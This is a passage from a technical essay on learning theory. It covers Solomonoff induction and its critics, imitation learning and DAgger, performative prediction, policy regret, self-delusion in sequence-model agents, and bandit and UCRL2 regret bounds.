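ξ(x) = Σ w(i) νᵢ(x).

The mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. This is a weighted average of the individual predictions. Bayes' rule updates the weights after every bit, so predictors that gave high probability to the data gain weight.

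No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i) νᵢ(x) for every predictor on the list and every sequence. This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms gives

−log ξ(x) + log νᵢ(x) ≤ −log w(i).

The left side is the mixture's regret against predictor i, which never exceeds a fixed number, no matter how long the sequence is or who chose it. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days, and the predictor that assigns these probabilities has weight 1/1000. The mixture loses at most 10 bits more than that predictor over the entire future. By contrast, the regret bound for exponential weights grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Log loss allows a constant bound because an unsure learner can state an intermediate probability instead of following one expert.

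A second guarantee applies if the data come from a source μ that is on the list. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, measures the error at step t by the squared Hellinger distance hₜ, which is the sum of (√ξ − √μ)² over the possible next bits, with ξ and μ standing for the two predicted probabilities of each. The total expected error satisfies

Σ E[hₜ] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)),

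where the sum runs over all time steps. If the source is deterministic, the mixture's error can simply be 1 − p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Since 1 − p ≤ −ln p, the total error is at most −ln ξ(x), and dominance makes this at most ln(1/w(μ)) because μ(x) = 1. For random sources, the proof goes through the relative entropy, which is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)). *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses the same quantity to bound the expected number of wrong guesses.

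Since the total expected error is finite, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The proof doesn't require independent bits or a source that stays the same over time. However, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* points out that the bound limits only the expected total, so future error is small for most histories but not necessarily for the one observed.

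### The universal prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed putting every computable predictor on the list and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. This is Solomonoff induction. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on some fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate every other. If no valid program is the beginning of another, a result called Kraft's inequality ensures that the numbers 2^(−K(ν)) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as weights. They form the universal prior. The total expected error is then at most

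K(μ) ln 2,

which is about 69 for a source with a 100-bit program. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff proved the first such bound, for squared error, 14 years after his original proposal.

We can also describe the universal prior without using Kolmogorov complexity. If a universal machine receives fair coin flips as its program, the chance that the flips begin with a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n). The probability M(x) that the machine's output begins with x equals the mixture's probability of x up to a constant factor.

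Hutter extends the guarantee to decisions with losses between 0 and 1. If the learner always chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss under the mixture, the square root of its total expected loss is at most √(2K(μ) ln 2) greater than the square root of the total expected loss of a predictor that knows μ. If μ has a 100-bit program and the informed predictor would make 300 mistakes on average, the learner makes at most about 846 on average. If the informed predictor would make 30,000, the learner makes at most about 34,200, so the proportional difference shrinks as the data accumulate.

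Hutter also argues that the universal prior can confirm general laws, which some standard priors cannot. Suppose each raven is black with an unknown probability θ, and the learner starts with a uniform prior over θ. If it sees 1,000 ravens from a population of a million and all 1,000 are black, its probability that the whole population is black is still only about 0.1%. For an infinite population, that probability is zero. If the learner instead puts half its prior on θ = 1 and spreads the rest uniformly, the probability is about 99.9% whatever the population size. The universal prior gives some weight to θ = 1, and to every other computable value.

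The error bounds assume that the source is computable. The regret bound holds for every sequence and assumes only that the rival predictors are computable. This assumption is more modest because any predictor that people can program is computable, even if nature is not.

### Putnam's argument

The mixture over all computable predictors is not itself computable, however, so it is not usable if only computable predictors count as usable. In 1963 Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version. Given any computable predictor, a program can compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and output a bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 0.5. The resulting sequence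 is computable, but the predictor never gives more than 0.5 to the next bit, so it does not converge and loses at least 1 bit at every step. A program that generates this sequence loses nothing, so the predictor's regret against it grows without bound.

The mixture avoids this contradiction only because it is incomputable. Computing it would require a program that lists all the computable predictors, but any program that lists them all also lists some that at some point run forever without giving an answer.

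Around 1970, Leonid Levin avoided part of the problem by including the defective programs. A program on his list may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next bit may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that no further bit arrives. Such a distribution is called a semimeasure. Levin's class consists of the semicomputable semimeasures, whose values a program can approximate with estimates that rise toward the true value but give no bound on the remaining error. A program can list this whole class, and a mixture over the class is itself a member, so Putnam's contradiction doesn't arise for the semimeasures themselves.

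A prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the ratio of two rising estimates can go up and down. Sterkenburg proves that the predictions are not even semicomputable. If they were, a program could output 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passed 0.5, then output a single 0, and repeat. This sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would give 1 a probability above 0.5 just before each of infinitely many 0s. The predictions are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value but may move away from it on the way.

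Anyone who used the predictor would have to stop the computation and use the current estimate. Sterkenburg argues that if a program decides when to stop, the procedure is computable and fails by Putnam's argument. If no program decides, we can't really use the method. Admitting all limit-computable predictors to the list doesn't help, because the same argument then applies to limit-computable predictors. If we drop the computability requirement, we might as well use the plain mixture over computable sources, which gives proper probabilities and makes a more natural assumption about the data.

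### Does the construction justify a preference for simplicity?

Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the very strong claim that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference. The method combines Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, with advice attributed to Epicurus to keep every hypothesis that fits the data.

Sterkenburg doubts that convergence depends on Occam's razor. Convergence follows from dominance, which requires only that every predictor have a positive weight. A mixture with any other computable weights over Levin's class is also universal, and such weights provably give exactly the same set of universal semimeasures as coin-flip programs do. Hutter's partial answer is that no other prior with a short program can improve the error bound by more than a constant. But this constant can be larger than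 the amount of data a learner will ever see, and it depends on which universal machine defines program length.

The older objection is that the results depend on the choice of universal machine. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so the program lengths they assign differ by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large for suitably chosen machines. Someone could design a universal machine on which f₂ has a one-bit program and f₁ needs a thousand bits, and Solomonoff induction with that machine would favour f(0) = 9. More generally, any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which the probable strings have short descriptions, so any bias can be described as a preference for simplicity.

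Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) examines the standard replies to two objections. The first objection is that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. The second is that Solomonoff prediction is uncomputable, and they reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies conflict because the approximations lack the universality that makes the ideal predictors converge. Two people who approximate different universal priors may therefore disagree forever.

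This also weakens Solomonoff's idea that his predictor could be a gold standard for practical systems. Sterkenburg points out that any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal for a suitable choice of machine and time limit, so the goal of approximating it gives researchers little guidance. He thinks they would do better to study which inductive biases their methods have and where those biases are appropriate.

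### Simplicity relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning. Drawing on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they replace it with accessibility, which is how easily a learner could get a predictor given everything it already has. For example, a compressed file or a short download command can specify the text of *Hamlet*, but the title alone is enough for someone who has memorised the play.

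Formally, q is a string containing everything the learner can look up, such as a copy of the web, and M^q(x) is the probability that a coin-flip program with access to q produces output beginning with x. A rival predictor has code p, which may be infinitely long and may contain data. The information that p holds about x, for a learner who already has q, is

MI^q(p : x) = log( M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x) ),

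where M^{p,q} has access to both strings. This is how much loss the learner would save by being able to look at p. Their Theorem 3 states that for every p, q and finite sequence x,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) + c,

where c depends only on the reference machine. The subtracted term is what q reveals about x to someone who already has p. It can't be negative by more than a constant, so MI^q(p : x) plus a constant is also a bound.

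The proof again uses dominance. A coin-flip program with access to p has a fixed chance of beginning with the instruction to run p, so the rival's probability for x is at most a constant times M^p(x). The regret is therefore at most log(M^p(x)/M^q(x)) plus a constant. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by M^{p,q}(x) splits the logarithm into the theorem's two terms.

The new bound can be much tighter than −log w(i). For example, a rival might consist of a short program and an infinite table of random bits. Describing this rival takes infinitely many bits, so a bound based on description length is useless. But the table holds no information about x, so Theorem 3 still guarantees small regret.

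A companion theorem limits how much anyone can reliably improve on M^q. Suppose an engineer writes a program of length |r| that generates predictors from q and random bits. On average, the predictors contain at most |r| bits of information about x, plus a constant. An 800-bit program might generate a much better predictor by chance, but its predictors can't be expected to beat M^q by much more than 800 bits. If the engineer has useful data, she can put them in q.

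This is only a partial answer to No Free Lunch. If the true function is f₂, a learner whose background favours straight lines will still predict f(0) = 0 and be wrong. Theorem 3 makes the error excusable, since a rival that reliably does better must contain information that the learner lacked, but it doesn't make the prediction any more likely to be right. Ebtekar and colleagues say they can't be sure M^q will predict accurately. Sterkenburg compares this general strategy to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tried to show that induction succeeds if any method does. That is a good reason to use induction, but it isn't evidence that its predictions will be correct.

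One proposal is to use the machine one actually has, with all the information one can reach. If that information, q, is finite, one can build it into the machine, so M^q is just the ordinary universal prior for a particular machine. The proposal gives an independent reason to prefer some machines to others, which Sterkenburg had asked for. But two learners with different information will have different priors, so Neth's conclusion that there is no single universal prior still stands.

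The constant c also remains. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that people could agree on a basic reference machine chosen to keep such constants small and include interpreters for their preferred languages in q. How small the constants need to be depends on the amount of data. In the 19-point example, a learner that guesses uniformly loses 81 bits over the 19 inputs, so if c were 100, Theorem 3 would not guarantee that M^q beats guessing.

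Incomputability is a more serious problem in practice. Putnam's construction still yields a sequence on which M^q loses at least 1 bit per step. A rival could predict that sequence by approximating M^q closely enough, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that the rival's running time would grow faster than any computable function, so they don't consider it a realistic competitor. However, the guarantee in Theorem 3 doesn't carry over to a usable approximation of M^q. They describe one that runs all programs in parallel and competes with every predictor that is both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the predictor's program. This gives some guidance about which approximations to prefer, though a learner could hardly follow it for programs of even a hundred bits.

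A learner with a long past must also decide whether to treat that past as part of q or as the beginning of x. Suppose the past is a long run of 0s. If the run is part of x, the probability of a 1 goes to zero as the run gets longer. If the run is in q and the learner starts afresh, that probability never falls below some positive level, because the learner must compete with predictors that are judged only on what comes next. Restarting gives a separate guarantee for each episode, but it multiplies the bound on total regret by the number of episodes.

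Finally, Theorem 3 covers only log loss. Suppose instead that the learner predicts the next bit and loses 1 for each mistake. An adversary can then force any deterministic learner into a regret of at least half the sequence's length against "always 0" or "always 1", although neither of these predictors contains any information about the sequence. Hutter's bound covers this loss, but only if a computable source generates the data. Ebtekar and colleagues consider that assumption weak support for a general theory, since the source could be arbitrarily complex. They speculate that their theorem might extend to other losses with a different information term, one that also counts what the solution to the halting problem relative to q reveals about the sequence, but they leave the analysis to future work.

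## What changes when the learner's actions change its data?

In the settings covered so far, a learner's errors did not affect the data it saw next. The easiest way to see what happens when they do is to train a classifier in the ordinary way and then let it choose actions.

### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from records of an expert doing the task. The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which treats each step in the records as a labelled example, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label. A company could train an email assistant this way on a year of a secretary's work. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the i.i.d. assumption, because the learned policy influences its later inputs. The assistant is trained on a mailbox the secretary kept in order, but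 the mailbox it works in depends on how it handled earlier emails.

Suppose the task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone's average error rate is ε in the situations the expert meets. Until its first mistake the clone stays in those situations, so the chance that it makes any mistake is at most εT. After a mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training guarantees nothing. At worst it then pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Its expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most

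εT × T = εT².

For a classifier whose mistakes don't affect later inputs, the bound is εT. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 1 and the earlier bound is 100. No policy's total loss can exceed 100, so the earlier bound rules nothing out.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple model of the worst case. Suppose the clone errs independently with probability ε at each step and never recovers from its first error. That error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins T − t + 1 steps. In our example, the clone has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and it loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average. Cutting ε to 0.001 reduces the average loss to 4.9 steps, far more than the 0.1 mistakes a classifier with the same error rate would average over 100 predictions.

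A clone can do badly even if its mistakes are reversible. Suppose a program copies a string of identical bits by repeating the last bit it wrote, but writes the opposite bit 1% of the time. After one slip, it keeps writing the wrong bit until it slips again. On average, about 29 of the first 100 bits are wrong.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the expert's labels for the situations the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), begins with ordinary cloning. It then runs the clone, asks the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, adds these labels to the data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats. In our example, the secretary would go through the mailbox as the assistant left it and mark the right action at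 each step.

The guarantee depends on how much a single mistake can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let u be the most it can add, and let ε now be the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Imagine a run in which the clone controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the clone one more step raises the expected cost by at most u times the chance that it errs at that step. Summing over all T steps shows that the clone's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. If the expert can correct any mistake at a cost of 1, the bound in our example is 1. If some mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

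Ross and colleagues treat each round of DAgger's training as a round of online learning to show that it produces a clone with a low error rate in its own situations. A policy's loss in a round is its error rate in the situations that the current clone visits. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. The clones' average loss is then close to that of the best single policy on the pooled data, so at least one clone does nearly that well in its own situations. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T. However, the best policy on the pooled data has to imitate how the secretary handles messes she would never have made, which may be harder than imitating her ordinary work.

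Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The expert was a person in the first case and a planning program in the second. The program could label as many situations as the algorithm requested, but a human expert, such as a secretary, may not be willing to label that many.

### Treating a whole run as one example

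Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can do better than the εT² bound suggests. They train the clone by minimising its total log loss on the expert's recorded actions. Steps within a run depend on each other, but separate runs are independent draws from one distribution, so the analysis can treat each run as a single example.

Let ρ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. It doesn't matter which of them is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most Rρ. For a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to a finite class Π, training on n runs ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, a shortfall of at most

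8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, about 3,060 runs keep the shortfall to at most 5% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell's bound. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps may mean that the clone makes one mistake in most runs, or that it errs at every step in one run out of a hundred and makes no mistakes in the rest. Their older analysis starts from the error rate per step, which can't distinguish these cases, while log loss on whole runs limits how many runs contain any mistake.

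This result requires the clone to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it has a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T. If each step can also earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows with T² again. If the expert acts at random, the shortfall may shrink only as 1/√n. The expert's policy must also be in the class. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) covers the case where it isn't. Cloning errors can then grow quadratically again, and interaction helps.

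Under these conditions, even an expert who answers the learner's questions helps little. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two candidate policies on which every method, interactive or not, has a shortfall of order T/n, even though any single mistake lowers the reward by at most 1. They also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of different lengths. After they rescaled the rewards to remove the effect of length, the clones did no worse on long runs than on short ones.

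### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' bound counts only exact matches as agreement between the clone and the expert. A robot arm's actions are real numbers, such as the torque at a joint, and a learned torque almost never equals the expert's exactly. Even a very good clone therefore disagrees with the expert somewhere with probability 1, so the bound is useless here.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the difficulty is real. They consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody is controlling the system and when the expert is. For some families of such systems, a learner can reach a small error e on the expert's data. But if its policy is a smooth function of the current state, with or without a fixed amount of random noise, its error when it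 acts can be as large as a constant times

min(1.05^T × e, c),

where the cap c depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations aren't enough to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well on the demonstrations will therefore destabilise one of the systems, and small errors in that system grow exponentially. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this by considering only policies that keep the real system stable.

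The theorem doesn't apply to some common robotics techniques. One is action chunking, in which the policy picks several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. Its errors then can't influence its choices within a chunk, and the system's own stability reduces those errors. In simulations on one of the hard systems, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better. Chunks of four or eight actions improved it further, but every learned policy eventually did worse than applying no control at all.

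Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy alongside chunking. But if the system is unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from an arbitrary expert's demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. The simulated walking robot, whose actions were also continuous, showed no such growth.

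### Predictions that shift the distribution

A program that only makes predictions can also change its data. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The performative risk of a model with parameters θ is its expected loss on D(θ), the distribution that deploying it produces. Retraining fits each new model to the distribution that the previous one produced:

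θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ).

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Suppose that changing the model's parameters θ by one unit shifts the data distribution by at most s, and that shifting the distribution by one unit moves the best-fitting θ by at most k. The size of a shift is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sk, so retraining converges if sk < 1. Such a k exists if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss lacks either property or the distribution reacts too strongly to changes in θ.

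A stable model may not be the best one. In their coin example, a feature X is 1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the forecast influences the coin. Let the true probability of heads be 0.5 + 0.1X + 0.3θX. With squared loss, each retraining replaces θ with 0.1 + 0.3θ. Starting from 0, θ becomes 0.1, 0.13, then 0.139, and converges to about 0.143. For X = 1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 64.3%, which matches the true probability.

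But the lowest performative risk is at θ = 0.25. That model forecasts 75% when the true probability is 67.5%. Its average loss is still slightly lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the distribution changes too abruptly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that the two models can otherwise be far apart, and gives conditions under which developers can minimise performative risk directly.

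The map D(θ) depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses an extension in which the new distribution also depends on the previous one, and studies retraining on finite samples. Modeling an email assistant requires at least this extension, since a customer it has driven away won't return just because the developers restore last month's model.

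### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a client replies unpleasantly whenever the assistant's previous message was curt, and pleasantly otherwise. An unpleasant reply carries a loss of 1 and a pleasant one a loss of 0. An assistant that is always curt loses 1 in every round after the first. Its standard regret is still zero, because standard regret changes only the current action and holds the past fixed, while each round's loss depends on the previous message.

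Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as a better measure. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the actions x₁ to xₜ. To evaluate a fixed action y, standard regret compares the learner's total loss with

Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y),

while policy regret compares it with

Σ fₜ(y, …, y),

the loss the learner would have had if it had chosen y from the start. The curt assistant's policy regret over T rounds is T − 1.

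No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. For any learner, an adversary can pick an action that the learner has some probability p of taking first. If the learner takes it first, every later loss is 1. Otherwise, every later loss is 0. The learner's expected policy regret is at least p(T − 1), while its standard regret is again zero.

A guarantee is possible if the losses depend only on the current action and the last m actions. The learner divides the rounds into blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and learns only from the block's average loss. Earlier choices affect just the first m rounds of each block, so for long blocks this average is roughly the loss the learner would have had per round if it had always taken that action. With a fixed number of actions and feedback only on the action taken, Arora and colleagues obtain policy regret that grows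 as T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, this means blocks of around a hundred rounds, ignoring constants, so the assistant would have to be polite for around a hundred messages in a row to find out whether politeness works.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

One can turn a sequence predictor into an agent by training it on an expert's histories and sampling its actions from its predictions of what the expert would do. Language models generate text in much the same way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this method can fail even if the predictor is perfect.

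In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. A predictor that doesn't know gives each box a probability of 1/2, and when it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly concludes that the prize is there. When the predictor itself chooses box 1 at random, it adds this choice to its history and computes as before that the prize is certainly in box 1, although the correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion.

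If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) represents what the choice reveals about the expert's knowledge. An agent that chose a without knowing θ has to leave this factor out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) comes from the study of causation and marks an intervention, where something outside the usual causes sets the value of a. Before the box is opened there is no observation, so the first formula gives box 1 a probability of 1 and the second gives 1/2.

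An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can even become more confident in a choice after a bad result. Suppose one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An agent tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%. Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of agent three times for twenty rounds. Two of the three agents that counted their choices as evidence ended up on a wrong machine. The three that treated their choices as interventions all chose the best machine at least eight times in the last ten rounds.

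The problem disappears if the agent sees everything the expert's choices depended on, and it is small if the observations reveal most of it. An office log may well leave some of this information out. A secretary might phone a supplier before paying an invoice, but the log would show only the payment. An assistant trained on that log could pay an invoice on a guess and then treat its own payment as evidence that the invoice was genuine. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that the expert's policy uses only what the agent can see.

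More records don't help, even if they contain every possible history. When the agent's action differs from the recorded one, that record no longer shows what would happen next. Another record that begins with the agent's action doesn't help either, because the hidden fact may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues instead have an expert who knows the hidden fact say what she would do at each step of the agent's own run. The agent learns to predict her answer, but the run continues with the agent's action. DAgger collects labels in much the same way, but its advantage over cloning shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the expert. When a fact is hidden from the agent, the labels are needed however good the predictor is. Ortega and colleagues left open how to learn from records alone, which would require assumptions about what is hidden.

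In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are evidence and the model's words are interventions, although both appear as text in the history. Retraining the model on its own output as if people had written it reinforces its errors.

The standard definition of an environment assigns probabilities to observations and rewards but not to actions. An agent with a prior over environments therefore updates only on what follows its actions, not on the actions themselves. If its prior is over whole histories, including actions, the agent must avoid treating its own choices as evidence.

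## How much harder is learning to act than learning to predict?

Suppose a lock takes a sequence of 20 left-or-right choices and gives a reward of 1 for the one correct sequence and 0 for every other. There are 2^20 possible sequences, a little over a million. In i.i.d. classification, about 370 labelled examples are enough to pick a good rule from a realizable class of this size. An agent that tries the sequences one after another needs about 524,000 tries on average, and no method does better if every sequence is equally likely to be correct.

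Predicting whether a random sequence will open the lock is easy, because always answering "no" is wrong only about once in a million times. Opening the lock is harder because the agent gets no feedback on the actions it didn't take. A learner can check every rule in a class against one labelled message, whereas a failed try eliminates only one sequence. If the lock jammed at the first wrong choice, each failure would reveal one more correct choice, and 21 tries would always be enough.

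Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, bound the number of tries needed in every problem of this type, where each action always pays 0 or always pays 1. Let σ be the highest probability of hitting a paying action that a fixed way of choosing at random can guarantee, whichever candidate is true. To find a paying action with probability 1 − ε, an agent needs at least (1 − ε)/σ − 1 tries, and about ln(1/ε)/σ are enough. For the lock, σ is 2^(−20), so a 99% chance of success takes at least 1.04 million tries. The number of candidates matters less than how easily an agent can find a paying action by chance. If at least half of the sequences opened the lock, there would be far more candidates for the set of working sequences, but 9 random tries would be enough.

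### Optimism in bandits

Most rewards are less extreme than the lock's. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among A actions, called arms, each of which gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with a fixed, unknown mean. Its choices don't affect the rewards available in later rounds. An email assistant faces roughly this problem if it can word a payment reminder in ten ways and gets a reward of 1 whenever the customer pays within a week.

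Always using the wording with the best average so far can fail badly. If the best wording happens to fail on its first try and another succeeds, the best one has an average of 0 and the assistant may never try it again. The usual remedy is optimism under uncertainty, in which the agent judges each arm by the highest mean reward that its data make plausible. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n rewards lies within

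r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, r is 0.23 after 50 tries and 0.115 after 200. The agent picks the arm for which the average plus r is highest. If the arm turns out to be good, the agent has lost nothing, and if it is bad, the extra data bring its upper limit down.

To bound the regret, suppose that every arm's true mean lies within r of its average. The chosen arm's upper limit is at least the best arm's upper limit, which is at least the best arm's true mean. The chosen arm's true mean is at most 2r below its upper limit, so the round adds at most 2r to the regret, and r is proportional to 1/√n. Over n tries of one arm, the regret adds up to at most a multiple of √n, and over T rounds the total is largest when the agent tries all A arms equally often. The regret is then at most of order A × √(T/A) = √(AT), apart from a logarithmic factor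 that comes from making all the intervals hold at once. No algorithm can improve on √(AT) in the worst case by more than a constant factor. If every other arm is worse than the best by at least g, the agent drops each of them after about (ln T)/g² tries, so the regret is at most around A(ln T)/g.

The exponential-weights algorithm does much better because it gets feedback on every option in every round. With 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, its regret bound is 186, while √(AT) is about 3,160. With a million options, its bound is 263, but √(AT) is 100,000, ten times the number of rounds. When the learner gets feedback only on the option it chose, the bound grows with the square root of the number of options rather than the square root of its logarithm.

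### UCRL2 and the diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended optimism to Markov decision processes (MDPs) with S states and A actions, in which the agent has one continuous stream of experience without resets. For each state and action, their algorithm, UCRL2, records the number of times n the agent took that action there, the average reward, and how often each next state followed. At step t, it treats an MDP as plausible if, for every state and action, the mean reward is within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ)/(2n)) of the recorded average and the transition probabilities differ from the recorded frequencies by at most √(14S ln(2At/δ)/n) in total.

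UCRL2 finds a plausible MDP whose best policy earns nearly the highest long-run average reward that any plausible MDP allows, and follows that policy. To find this MDP, the algorithm shifts as much probability as the limits allow toward the most valuable next states. It keeps the policy until it has taken some action in some state as often in the current phase as in all earlier phases together, and then recomputes. Over T steps it recomputes at most about SA log₂(8T/(SA)) times, which matters because each change of policy can leave the agent far from the states that the new policy favors.

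The diameter D measures how long it can take to get from one state to another. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages over all pairs. If an assistant needs at least 200 steps to regain an offended client's trust, D is at least 200. If it can never regain that trust, D is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

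With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 DS √(AT ln(T/δ)).

The comparator here is T times the best long-run average reward, which differs from the best policy's expected total reward by at most order D. The proof resembles the one for bandits. If the true MDP is plausible, the reward predicted by the optimistic MDP is at least almost as high as the best policy can earn, so the regret comes from the agent receiving less reward than predicted. An error in the transition probabilities increases regret by at most the error's size times the difference in value between the best and worst states. That difference is at most D, because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in D steps on average and misses at most 1 unit of reward per step. Adding up the transition errors over all SA state-action pairs gives D × √S × √(SAT).

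Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, and for any S and A of at least 10, D ≥ 20 log_A S and T ≥ DSA, there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 √(DSAT). Apart from constants and logarithms, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(DS), or about 71 for 100 states and a diameter of 50. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) reduces the upper bound to order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any state and action. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) claims to close the gap with a different algorithm. Even if the MDP changes ℓ − 1 times, restarting UCRL2 on a fixed schedule keeps the regret to order ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A, provided the diameter never exceeds D.

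In one version of the lock, the agent can see how many correct choices it has made in a row, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. This MDP has 21 states, two actions and a diameter of 20. An agent that chooses at random needs about 2.1 million steps on average to open the lock, while one that remembers which choices moved it forward makes at most 20 mistakes. UCRL2's regret bound has no term like 2^20, but its constants are so large that, for δ = 0.01, it guarantees no reward in about the first six trillion steps. The bound has to hold even for the worst MDP of this size, and the lock is an easy one.

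If the agent can't see its progress, every sequence of choices so far becomes a separate state, and there are over a million of them. Realistic problems are even larger, and a mailbox described by just 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states. Since √(DSAT) is smaller than T only when T exceeds DSA, an agent with that many states has to generalise from some of them to others, as a classifier does.

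### The decision-estimation coefficient

In classification, the VC dimension shows how much data a class requires. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, looked for a counterpart that covers both bandits and reinforcement learning. In each round of their framework, the learner makes a decision π and receives a reward and an observation drawn from M*(π), where M* is the true model. In a bandit, a decision is an arm. In reinforcement learning, it is a whole policy, which the agent follows for one episode before the environment resets. UCRL2 does not need these resets. The learner has a class H of models that contains M*.

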